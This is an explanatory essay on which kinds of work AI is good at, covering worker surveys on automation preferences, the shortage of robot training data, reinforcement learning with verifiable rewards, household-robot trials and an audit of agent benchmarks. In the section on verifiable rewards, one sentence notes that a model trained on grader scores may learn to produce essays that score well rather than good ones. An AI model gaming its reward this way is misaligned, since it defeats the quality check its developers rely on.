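The claim that AI is best at "creative and communicative" work groups together different kinds of communication, such as writing a newsletter and calming an angry customer. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* that AI exposure differs between these two.

The researchers asked 202 American workers to rate a total of 171 tasks from their own occupations on 33 statements about meaning, such as whether a task needs new ideas, feels pointless or helps to build relationships. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then answered the same questions in the role of a worker for 10,131 tasks. The main comparison uses GPT-4o's ratings for 3,179 tasks with high AI exposure and 2,349 with low exposure.

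On a five-point scale, the exposed tasks scored higher than the others for creativity (by 0.29 points), feeling happy (0.13) and freedom in how to do the work (0.11). They scored lower for in-person interaction (0.23), emotional awareness (0.21), building relationships (0.15) and social support (0.11). Typical exposed tasks are an art director's layouts and an actuary's probability tables, while typical tasks in the other group are counselling students and presenting an offer to a home seller.

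WORKBank has similar findings on dealing with people. Interpersonal communication was a prominent feature of the tasks that workers and experts placed at H5. The tasks that workers least wanted to hand over also include telling travellers about changes to their bookings and contacting suppliers. So at least some communication work is both valued and relatively hard for AI, contrary to what the complaint predicts. The complaint is more accurate for communication that produces a document.

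The result about creativity and happiness needs more caution. Ranjit and colleagues measured exposure with an index that matches task descriptions to AI patents. A task can count as exposed because someone has patented a relevant invention, even if the invention doesn't work well enough to use. The index also doesn't separate automation from augmentation.

The differences between exposed and less exposed tasks are also small. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human workers' ratings by 1.1 points on average, nearly four times the largest of those differences. Human raters disagreed with one another almost as much. Random disagreement averages out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias doesn't. GPT-4o might rate creative work as happier than it is because people so often write about it that way. For example, it rated the planning that poets and creative writers do before a project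 3.8 out of 4 for value, while the human rating was 2.0.

Ranjit and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the 171 tasks using only human ratings. The results agreed on six of the seven differences. The exception was creativity, which had shown the largest difference and matters most to the complaint. They attribute this to the human raters underestimating how much novelty their tasks involve. That is hard to accept without more evidence, because the raters were very familiar with these tasks and GPT-4o has no experience doing the job. The findings on happiness and freedom are better supported, but those differences are only about a tenth of a point.

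The same project asked 197 AI developers what character an AI system should have. Developers leaned towards imaginative systems and workers towards practical ones, which seems to fit the complaint that AI development targets the tasks people least want to give up. However, the main version of this comparison, which also relied on GPT-4o's ratings, found a clear gap in only two sectors, production and transport. When humans supplied the ratings, this was one of the traits on which the two groups differed least.

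Experts rate AI as slightly better at tasks that workers want to lose, but judging by patents, it is slightly more relevant to tasks that make workers happy. Both findings can be true, because people sometimes want help with work they like, and patents may not match expert opinion about what AI can do. Both relationships are weak, and neither comes close to showing that AI takes over the enjoyable work and leaves people the drudgery.

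### Pointless according to whom?

In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) tested whether workers are willing to give up pointless tasks, using a scale based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". Workers rated how far they agreed with five statements about a task, such as that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, or that they did it only for bureaucracy or appearances.

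Workers wanted automation more for tasks they saw as more pointless. When perceived pointlessness was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, automation desire was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). Workers also thought AI would need less of their involvement in pointless tasks, by 0.22 points. When they imagined handing such tasks over, they wanted AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and they cared less about explanations.

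This analysis uses the same workers and tasks as Ranjit and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for the other findings from that survey. Workers clearly wanted to be rid of pointless tasks, but none of the statements about pointlessness was among the seven that separated more exposed tasks from less exposed ones. Pointless tasks therefore seem neither more nor less exposed to AI than other tasks, as measured by the patent index.

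The statistical model behind the 0.39 also accounts for the task and the occupation, so the estimate mainly compares people who do the same task. Two lawyers may disagree about whether drafting a contract protects the client or just produces paper for a file. Preparing and reviewing legal documents had a high pointlessness score, as did processing loan applications. Such differences of opinion fit WORKBank's finding that most of the variation in automation desire isn't between tasks. A developer who wants to automate pointless work therefore can't identify it from O\*NET alone.

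Ghia and colleagues note that seemingly pointless tasks may still serve compliance or accountability. A nurse in their survey found recording vital signs less meaningful than interpreting diagnostic tests, but other staff may need the record. If AI can keep that record reliably, the hospital will still have it without the nurse having to do the work.

### Adding the manual work back in

WORKBank and the survey by Ranjit and colleagues both focus on tasks people do with computers. This is reasonable for studies of software, but the answer can depend entirely on which tasks are included. The scores in the following table are invented.

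| Task | Wish to hand it over (1–5) | AI capability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a book cover | 1 | 3 |
| Writing an article | 2 | 4 |
| Preparing invoices | 4 | 4 |
| Scheduling appointments | 5 | 5 |
| Washing up | 4 | 1 |
| Cleaning the bathroom | 5 | 1 |
| Cooking dinner | 2 | 1 |

Whether the complaint looks right depends on which tasks are included. On the four computer tasks alone, AI scores an average of 4.5 on the work people want to lose (invoices and appointments) and 3.5 on the work they want to keep (the cover and the article), so the complaint looks wrong. Adding washing up and cleaning the bathroom lowers the average for unwanted work to 2.75, and the complaint looks right. Adding cooking as well, which people in the BEHAVIOR-1K survey were relatively keen to keep, lowers the average for wanted work to 2.67, and the difference nearly disappears.

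*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) covers 754 occupations, which include manual jobs and account for 92% of US employment. Yu combined 21 O\*NET ratings of working conditions, such as hazardous equipment, noise and repetition, into an index of how dull, dirty and dangerous each job is, then compared it with two measures of AI exposure. One estimates whether language models could save time on an occupation's tasks. The other, from 2021, matches a broader set of AI applications to the abilities an occupation requires.

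Jobs with more exposure had better conditions on both measures of exposure. Within the same broad family of occupations, a job one standard deviation higher in language-model exposure scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on the index of bad conditions. With the broader exposure measure, it scored 0.53 standard deviations lower. Yu counts 286 occupations, with about 41 million jobs, that have worse-than-median conditions and exposure at or below the median on both measures. They include construction labourers, heavy truck drivers, nursing assistants, restaurant cooks and housekeeping cleaners.

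Most of this pattern for language models arises because they can't do physical work. When Yu compared jobs with similar physical demands, the difference shrank from 0.34 (in a slightly smaller sample) to 0.09. When Yu also adjusted for pay and the preparation a job requires, the 95% interval ran from 0.21 lower to 0.02 higher, which includes zero. For the broader measure, a difference of 0.19 remained, and its interval excluded zero.

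Adjusting for physical demands matters when judging whether developers neglect unpleasant work, because most of the apparent neglect disappears among equally physical jobs. What remains could be due to the difficulty of building robots, although the adjustment can't show whether more investment would have overcome that difficulty. A cleaner who wants to know whether language models are about to improve her working day can ignore the adjustment, because the physical demands are part of her job.

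The index counts both repetition and a lack of freedom as "dull". Jobs with high language-model exposure clearly tended to give workers more freedom to make decisions, but their link with less repetition was weaker, and its interval included zero. Ranjit and colleagues, using a different measure of exposure, also found that exposed tasks come with more freedom. This pattern may be the most consistent evidence for the complaint. But Yu had no data on what workers want, and an average for a whole occupation can't separate the nursing assistant's paperwork from the rest of her shift.

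### What people want AI to do outside work

Studies of occupations also miss unpaid work, the starting point of Maciejewska's post. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents across nine areas of life, including household management, creative work, personal finance and health. Each person considered one use from each area and said how much of the task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey ran from April to July 2026, so the answers are more than a year newer than WORKBank's.

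People were more willing to hand over communication and travel than mental health, physical health and professional tasks. Creative work and household management are in neither group. The willingness to hand over communication fits poorly with the view that people want to keep communicative work, although someone who wants help with an inbox may still want to speak to friends herself.

People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, even after the researchers controlled for trust, cost and other factors. People who trusted the AI agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task wanted more. Those open to at least some AI help also described the help they wanted. They asked for assistance or collaboration in 66% of the usable answers and for AI to carry out the task itself in 48%, with some asking for both. As in WORKBank,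 people commonly wanted something between keeping a task and giving it up.

This was not a representative poll. Everyone in it had already used AI, and an average of fewer than 60 people considered each task. There is even less evidence from creative workers. WORKBank's 17.1% figure for the arts draws on occupations with very few respondents, such as ten art directors and ten producers and directors. The figure is good reason to think many creative workers want to keep creative tasks, but it can't show how opinions vary among illustrators, musicians and novelists.

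### Wishes and abilities that keep moving

All of these surveys ask people to imagine an AI system that does the whole task, and the answers depend on what they imagine happening next. In WORKBank, the most common reason workers gave for wanting automation was to free time for higher-value work. But employees usually don't control what fills that time. If an employer fills it with more paperwork, or cuts the employee's hours, she may regret her answer. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers may hide their real views because they fear for their jobs or suspect surveillance.

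Preferences may also change with experience. The link that Wheeler and colleagues found between past use and wanting more automation could mean that people grow comfortable with AI once they try it, or equally that those who wanted automation tried AI first. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would need to survey the same editors repeatedly to find out whether they still want to keep writing after several years of working with AI.

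The capability ratings have aged faster, because WORKBank's experts were judging the systems of early 2025. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured capability more directly by asking experienced workers to grade AI output. The study covers more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that are at least partly text-based, 41 language models and over 60,000 evaluations. An answer passed if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the pass rate of leading models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. These figures predate more than a year of newer models.

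The improvement was broad, with similar gains on short and long tasks. Pass rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The second figure covers only the written side of those jobs, because Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical tasks. Even so, the models did better on repairers' written tasks than on lawyers', which doesn't fit a simple story in which AI development targets the most prestigious or expressive work. The study also drew only on tasks that GPT-4 had rated suitable for language models, so its results don't show how well AI does the rest of those jobs.

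In 2025, experts placed about a quarter of WORKBank's tasks in the zones where AI is less capable. Workers wanted to keep about half of these tasks and lose the rest. If AI becomes capable of all of them and workers' wishes stay the same, the share of AI-capable desk tasks that workers would rather keep will rise only from 42% to 44%. AI would then no longer be more capable of one kind of desk task than the other, and which tasks people lose would depend on who decides how to use it.

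## How data and checkable answers shaped AI's strengths

What desk work AI can do probably depends more on how many finished examples a model can learn from, and how easily a computer can tell a good attempt from a bad one, than on workers' likes and dislikes, which explain little.

### Learning from finished work

A language model starts out as a network of billions of adjustable numbers that produces gibberish. In training, a program feeds it a stretch of human writing and has it estimate how likely each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) is. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. For example, the network gradually learns to predict "days" after "payment is due within thirty". Over trillions of repetitions, it picks up grammar, facts and the usual shape of an invoice or a sonnet. Nobody has to mark its predictions,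 because the text already contains the correct next token.

Many image generators learn from captioned pictures in a similar way. A program adds random noise to a picture, and the network is trained to remove it, using the caption as a guide. After training, the network can turn pure noise into a new picture that follows a new caption.

Both methods need only the finished product. An essay doesn't record how its author's fingers moved, but a model doesn't need that information to write one. A photograph of a folded shirt, however, is nearly useless to a robot that has to fold one. The robot must send commands to its motors many times a second, so it needs examples that pair camera images with the joint movements that followed.

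People had already put essays, pictures and programs online for one another, but had no reason to record their wrist angles while doing laundry. *Teach and Grow* (2026) calls this stock of text and code an "unusual historical advantage" for language models, since similar robot data don't exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. Even then, demonstrations tend to leave out the most useful moments, such as a slipping grip or a recovery from a mistake.

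Robot developers have built on models trained on text. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that could also process images and was trained to produce robot actions directly. Such a model can already recognize a shirt and interpret the word "fold", but developers still have to train it to make the movements.

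### A hundred thousand years of reading

Robots have much less training data than large vision-language models. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train one of these models. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data.

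The text side of this estimate is easy to rebuild. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (2025). Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. Together these give

15.6 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 = 12 trillion words

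12 trillion words ÷ 300 per minute = 40 billion minutes ≈ 76,000 years

of reading without sleep. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need three times as long. So 100,000 years is about the right size.

It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* counts one token for each frame a robot records, at ten frames a second. At that rate, one robot would need more than 6,000 years to match the 2 trillion tokens used to train the older Llama 2, or about 70,000 years after allowing for time when it does nothing useful. Ten thousand robots could do it in seven years. The comparison between robot data and text is shakier than the arithmetic, because an hour of acting and an hour of reading may not teach a network the same amount.

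Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, prefers to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models on text and images together. In an interview quoted in Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, he put that gap at ten to a hundred times. Wing counters that thirty frames of a gripper creeping towards a cup contain much less information than thirty tokens of text. *From Tokens to States* (2026) counts samples instead of hours and finds about a billion recorded actions against ten trillion text tokens, a gap of ten thousand times. These estimates differ so widely that the 100,000-year figure is better read as a vivid way of saying "a lot" than as a forecast of when robots will catch up.

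The figure also applied only to one moment. By late 2026, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), leading robot models were learning from 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, or about one to two years. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a data supplier, collected more than 100,000 hours in one year. Goldberg's article itself contains a larger number than the one in its headline comparison. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. But sorting packages teaches a robot very little about handling shirts, so the shortage is of varied data as well as total hours.

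YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's estimate, including plenty of cooking and laundry. This footage doesn't easily solve the shortage, because a flat image doesn't show exactly how a hand moved in three dimensions. Simulation works well for walking and backflips but much less well for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

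Goldberg may have been too pessimistic about video. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that recordings of people help robots, but only once the robot data used in earlier training are large and varied enough. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, now pays people to film themselves working. According to its *Introducing Index*, they upload 4.9 years of footage every day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years. Figure says it is on the way to a hundredfold increase, which would cut this to about seven months.

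Some roboticists doubt that more data would be enough. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate on the question. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus argued that equations can't capture a task such as folding laundry, so robots have to learn it from experience. Aude Billard replied that real-world data are scarce and tasks endlessly varied, and that collecting more data without an underlying structure could produce brittle systems. If Billard is right, a lack of data only partly explains why we still don't have a laundry robot.

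### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast is called *Moravec's paradox*. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

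Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been refining sight and movement for a very long time, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People handle a shirt so easily that they don't notice how hard it is. Algebra feels hard because human brains are new to it, and it may be simple for a machine without that handicap.

Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, objects that nobody has tested the pattern. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, and AI researchers mostly discuss the interesting ones. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both. If enough tasks like these are left out, whatever is easy for people will be hard for machines among the tasks that remain. Object recognition was also a favourite example of the paradox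 until it improved dramatically around 2012, after researchers started running neural networks on graphics chips. The evolutionary history of eyesight can't explain that improvement, because it hadn't changed.

Moravec's paradox also poorly predicts the complaint's own examples. Chatting is effortless for most people, so by Moravec's reasoning it should be hard for a machine, yet chatbots became fluent before they could do arithmetic reliably. His evolutionary explanation is more convincing for why chores are harder than they look. A child who learns to fold a shirt in an afternoon relies on inherited skills of sight and grasp, which a robot has to get from data or engineering. The paradox therefore describes AI in the 1980s fairly well and partly explains why robots need so much training, but it is a poor guide to which ability AI will gain next.

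### When a computer can mark the work

Predicting the next token teaches a model to produce the kind of text people write, including their mistakes. To make models more accurate, developers add *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model practises on problems and an automatic check scores its answers. For example, the model might have to write a program that totals an invoice and adds 20% sales tax.

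1. A developer writes tests with known results. Items costing £10 and £5 must come to £18, for example, and an empty invoice must come to zero.
2. The model writes 16 different programs, and a computer runs the tests on each. A program that passes them all earns 1, and any other earns 0.
3. If four programs pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing program is 0.75 above the average, and each failing one is 0.25 below it.
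4. The training software changes the model's numbers so that the choices it made in the passing programs become more likely and the choices in the failing ones become less likely. Then it moves on to the next problem.

A mathematical proof can work in the same way if the model writes it in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody needs to have solved the problem before. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a programming task with tests, from competition maths, where someone must already know the answer. Formal proofs belong in the first group. Software tests are less reliable than proof checkers, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a refund that no test covered.

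This kind of practice works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If all 16 programs fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. Language models get that starting ability mostly from human text. Abundant data and easy checking therefore work best together, which is a large part of why AI is so good at writing software.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is." Wei lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality closely, and answers can be ranked from better to worse. An essay fails several of these, since readers disagree about how good it is and checking its facts may take longer than writing it did.

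Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei also notes, a test that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. Narayanan's objection to Moravec, that researchers see the pattern in the tasks they picked, applies here too. Still, the mechanism is clear enough that the rule doesn't depend entirely on benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the same point in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) by asking how far an AI can "practice" a task. To practice, the model needs to be able to reset the task, attempt it many times and get a reward. A computer can rerun a program's tests thousands of times an hour, but someone or something has to crumple a shirt again after each attempt at folding it.

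Plentiful data and cheap checking favour different work, as these rough judgements show.

| Work | Public examples to learn from | Checking an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Abundant | Cheap where good tests exist |
| Formal proofs | Fewer | Very cheap |
| Essays and illustrations | Abundant | Slow, and people disagree |
| Invoices and tax returns | Many guides, few real records | Cheap for sums, costly for judgement |
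| Driving | Few at first | Slow, and mistakes are dangerous |
| Folding shirts | Very few | Simple to judge, slow to repeat |

Training data alone can explain why AI produces fluent prose and striking pictures. If checkable answers matter more from here on, AI should improve faster at software and mathematics than at art and writing, and Maciejewska's examples will become less representative of its strengths. Essays have no checkable answer, so developers can have people or another model grade them, but a model trained this way may learn to produce essays that score well instead of essays that are good. Neither explanation depends on whether people enjoy the work. Both imply that AI should be good at programming, which many programmers love, and that it would also be good at bookkeeping if the data were available.

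### Paperwork and driving

AI's ability to do paperwork is harder to explain by the data available. Paperwork is digital and often dull, but businesses don't publish their ledgers and hospitals don't publish patient files. If models needed thousands of real examples of each task, they should be much worse at paperwork than at essays. There is little evidence of such a gap, since the experts in WORKBank rated AI as capable of most of the desk tasks that workers were more willing to hand over. Goldberg, who expects skilled trades to stay safe from robots for a long time, said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that jobs built on routine form-filling, such as hospital intake, will become more automated.

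The most likely reason is that much of the knowledge paperwork requires is public. Tax authorities publish their rules, software companies publish manuals, and a model trained on millions of letters can write a payment reminder. Details specific to one firm, such as which supplier always sends the wrong reference number, are harder to get. A model with access to the firm's own files can often find these while doing the job.

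Software can check only some paperwork. It can confirm that an invoice adds up, but whether an illustrator may deduct her studio rent could depend on facts that aren't on the form, and a tax office might not question the answer for years. Developers can create some of the missing checks in advance. For example, a company could pay accountants to complete thousands of invented tax returns and use their answers to grade the model's. This would cost money but wouldn't require robots, and it would give the model both the examples and the check it lacks.

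Both explanations imply that AI would master driving well after desk work, because driving is physical, the web contains little recorded steering, and a mistake can kill someone. Driving did take a long time. Normal Tech notes that Waymo, Google's sister company, began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. But these cars now carry paying passengers, and the essay describes them as already much safer than human drivers.

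Waymo built its self-driving taxis by paying to collect data that the internet didn't supply. The taxis record data as they work, and Waymo uses the data to improve them, which Goldberg calls a "data flywheel". The company also combines learning with older engineering methods, and remote staff help when a car meets something unfamiliar. Driving was easier to automate than housework in some ways. A car has only a few possible actions at any moment, as Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet* points out, while a robot in a kitchen has countless ones. So Waymo's success doesn't prove that the same effort would have produced a laundry robot by now, but it does show that data can be scarce because nobody has yet paid to collect them.

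### Household robots at the end of 2026

Household robots can now do some chores in homes they have never entered, but they fail too often to be left unsupervised. In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco area, where robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026) gives the count as 237 of 420 and reports that the scorers judged the trials blind.

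Under the strict scoring described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a single safety intervention by a person meant failure. But the test was Figure's own, and the company had trained the robots on these three chores elsewhere. The test therefore shows that they can cope with new rooms and objects, but not that they can take on new chores.

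Robots have also become better at laundry. In April, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduced a model that could fold laundry on a type of robot for which the company had no folding data. It succeeded with 80% of T-shirts, about as well as experienced human operators controlling that robot for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. By November, a humanoid in *Coordinating Humanoid Loco-Manipulation through Action-Conditioned Latent Foresight* (2026) had loaded a washing machine in all ten attempts. Its average success rate over seven tasks was 85.7%, which fell to 65.7% when the researchers changed the objects or their arrangement.

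Independent tests have produced weaker results. When the organisers of a simulated kitchen benchmark re-tested the system in *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), it succeeded in 23.6% of 1,500 attempts. It moved items from the sink to the counter 97% of the time but failed every time it tried to fetch the toast. Small changes in a room can also make robots fail. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), adding a mirror caused robot control systems to fail, though most of them could do most of the tasks without one.

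Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested leading language models on tasks much like those in Maciejewska's post. The models controlled a simulated humanoid after five practice runs at each task. Most of them played the full melody on a toy piano in most attempts. In 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack, and none of them put any laundry into the washing machine. These were general-purpose models with little practice, so specialised robot systems might do better at the laundry. But playing the piano mostly requires working out which key to press, while loading laundry requires handling damp fabric that changes shape in the robot's hand.

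The best results also often depend on unseen people. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes robots from its partner Weave folding customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, with remote specialists stepping in when a fold goes wrong. Levine put the robots' autonomy there at 92%, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If that is a share of running time, a person is in control for nearly five minutes of every hour.

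NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, relies on people much more. It was already on sale in October 2026, but an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). With a robot like this, another person still does the washing-up. Viewers can't always tell whether a robot is working on its own. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined videos from ten robot makers and found only three videos clearly labelled as autonomous, all from Figure.

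All of this could soon be out of date. On five robot benchmarks tracked in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system available in August 2026 could do a quarter of the tasks reliably (in at least four out of five attempts). By November, the best system could do 43%. On the hardest tasks for real robots, the best language model still finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that it would finish nine in ten within a year if the recent pace held, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the previous two years. The faster forecast is based on only three months of progress.

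### Chosen, or just easiest?

The early pattern looks much more like companies doing what was easiest than following a plan. Text and pictures were readily available, and OpenAI had listed a housework robot among its goals years before it released an image generator. A company that wanted quick progress would have started with language whether or not it cared about art.

But developers still chose the easiest path, and Figure's trial gives some idea of what recording housework might have achieved. The company compared two models with the same design and the same examples of the three chores. The model that had first learned from Figure's recordings of people at work succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that hadn't. According to 腾讯科技, the better model, unlike Figure's previous one, wasn't built on a ready-made vision-language model. So at least some of the progress on chores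 didn't depend on chatbots being developed first, and somebody could have started paying for recordings of housework earlier. It's harder to say how well that would have worked, since today's results also depend on chips and training methods that weren't available ten years ago.

There are signs that the big AI developers have started to choose differently. Playground found that the newest leading language models control robots much better than their programming skill would predict. It suggests that developers are now deliberately training them for this, though public results can't confirm it. If so, housework fell behind partly because it was difficult and partly because few people were trying hard. Difficulty is a weaker excuse for slow progress on paperwork, because a developer could buy the necessary examples and checks without building robots.

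## Which kinds of work AI benchmarks cover

Developers use benchmarks to compare a new model with their earlier models and with rivals' models. If researchers have built dozens of benchmarks for programming and hardly any for invoicing, progress on invoicing will be harder to see and will earn less credit, even if developers have plenty of invoices to train on. Research could then shift towards programming without anyone having decided that programming matters more.

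### How a benchmark can direct research

Suppose a university group publishes 500 invoicing problems, with a program that scores the answers. The group has to define success, and its program might check the total and the due date but not whether the covering note would annoy the client. Developers who try to raise the score will make their models better at totals and may ignore the note.

AI companies can also use benchmark scores to show that they are ahead of their rivals. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its announcement opened by calling the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks of AI capability". Academic researchers have a similar incentive. A higher score on a well-known benchmark gives reviewers a simple reason to accept a paper, while someone who reports progress on a chore that no benchmark covers first has to persuade them that the progress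 is real.

A benchmark can also become training material, because the program that grades the test can supply a verifiable reward during training. Toloka, which sells data to AI developers, offers task sets for both uses, and customers can make the grading looser for training and stricter for testing. It reports that one round of training on its business tasks raised an open-weight model's score on an outside customer-support benchmark by 7.6 percentage points. Toloka is reporting on its own product, but the same method made models good at programming.

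People who build benchmarks tend to believe that benchmarks steer the field. Snorkel AI, another data company, says a widely used test "sends a clear signal to the whole field." That is plausible, but it's hard to distinguish from the weaker claim that benchmarks follow what models can nearly do. A test that every model fails can't rank them, so builders have good reason to choose problems just within reach.

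Some benchmarks choose tasks partly for feasibility. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested office work that people want to hand over, but kept a task only if several AI agents' attempts, taken together, met more than 90% of the marking criteria. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* (Terzolo, Yi and colleagues) also screened jobs for feasibility before testing agents on them. If all benchmarks were built this way, the abundance of programming tests would mostly show that models were already getting good at programming, and a few more laundry tests would have had very little effect on what models can do. Benchmarks probably also influence which abilities developers improve, so counting them can't settle what caused what, though it can show which kinds of work developers have an easy way to compete on.

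### An audit of 43 benchmarks

The largest such count is in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026). It compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work that Americans do in 1,016 occupations.

1. From O\*NET, they built one tree that runs from 23 job families down to occupations and tasks, and another that sorts 41 skills, such as getting information or working with computers.
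2. They drew small batches of tasks from each large benchmark and stopped when new batches added almost nothing to the range of work covered. This left 10,288 tasks.
3. The language model GPT-5 read each task and picked every job family and skill that matched. More than three quarters of the tasks matched several job families, which is presumably why the results refer to 19,179 examples.
4. They set these counts beside the number of people in each job family and the total wages they earn.

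*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article about the audit, gives the counts for three job families. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Job family | Benchmark examples | US workers | Examples per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 5.2 million | 1,658 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | 61 |

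Computing and mathematics had 45% of all benchmark examples, more than the twenty job families not shown in this table combined. The field accounts for 7.6% of US employment, according to Wang and colleagues. Total earnings don't explain the concentration either, since managers earn $1,326 billion a year and computing workers earn $564 billion.

Some of the work that benchmarks neglect is mostly digital, so the need for robots can't explain all of the gaps. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label O\*NET tasks as digital or physical. It labelled 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, but management had only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law 0.3%. Personal care and service, which is poorly paid and mostly physical, also had little coverage. Altogether, the benchmarks reached 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%).

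Some of these figures are inconsistent. The 676 management examples in the table would be 3.5% of the total, not 1.4%. The 5.2 million computing workers are about 3% of the roughly 155 million jobs in the United States, so either the headcount or the 7.6% must measure something slightly different. The imbalance is large enough that correcting both discrepancies would not eliminate it.

Office support, which includes much paperwork, had about 17% of the benchmark examples and has about 12% of American jobs. It gets little attention compared with programming, but by this count researchers have not neglected it, contrary to what the complaint about AI would suggest.

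### How far to trust the mapping

Human annotators who reviewed a sample of GPT-5's choices agreed with about nine in ten, though it is easier to agree with an existing answer than to reach the same one from scratch. The disagreements show that some tasks fit more than one category. "Build a music recommendation system" could count as media work because of what the system is for, or as computing because someone has to program it. If GPT-5 often chose computing in such cases, the audit would somewhat overstate the concentration in computing.

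Sampling probably matters more. Three benchmarks contain about two thirds of the 72,342 tasks. One of them, WorkArena, has 16,833 routine office tasks, of which the audit used 300. The audit also used 300 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. Its results therefore depend heavily on how many benchmarks a field has, and counting every task could give quite different results. Neither count measures how much attention developers give a benchmark, and a famous test with nine public examples might influence them far more than an obscure one with thousands.

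Wang and colleagues report that benchmarks focus on getting information and working with computers, which account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by how important each skill is to each job. The average share across the 41 skills is 2.4%, however, which weakens the finding because neither skill is less common than average. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, skills such as motivating subordinates and developing teams had no tasks at all. Many workers want to keep the parts of their jobs that involve dealing with people, which AI does relatively badly, but the lack of tests could be a cause or a consequence of that weakness.

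### Programming, but not art

Wang and colleagues think the pattern arises mostly because researchers prefer work with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Programming would fit this preference very well, and the supply of programming benchmarks may help explain why AI is so good at it.

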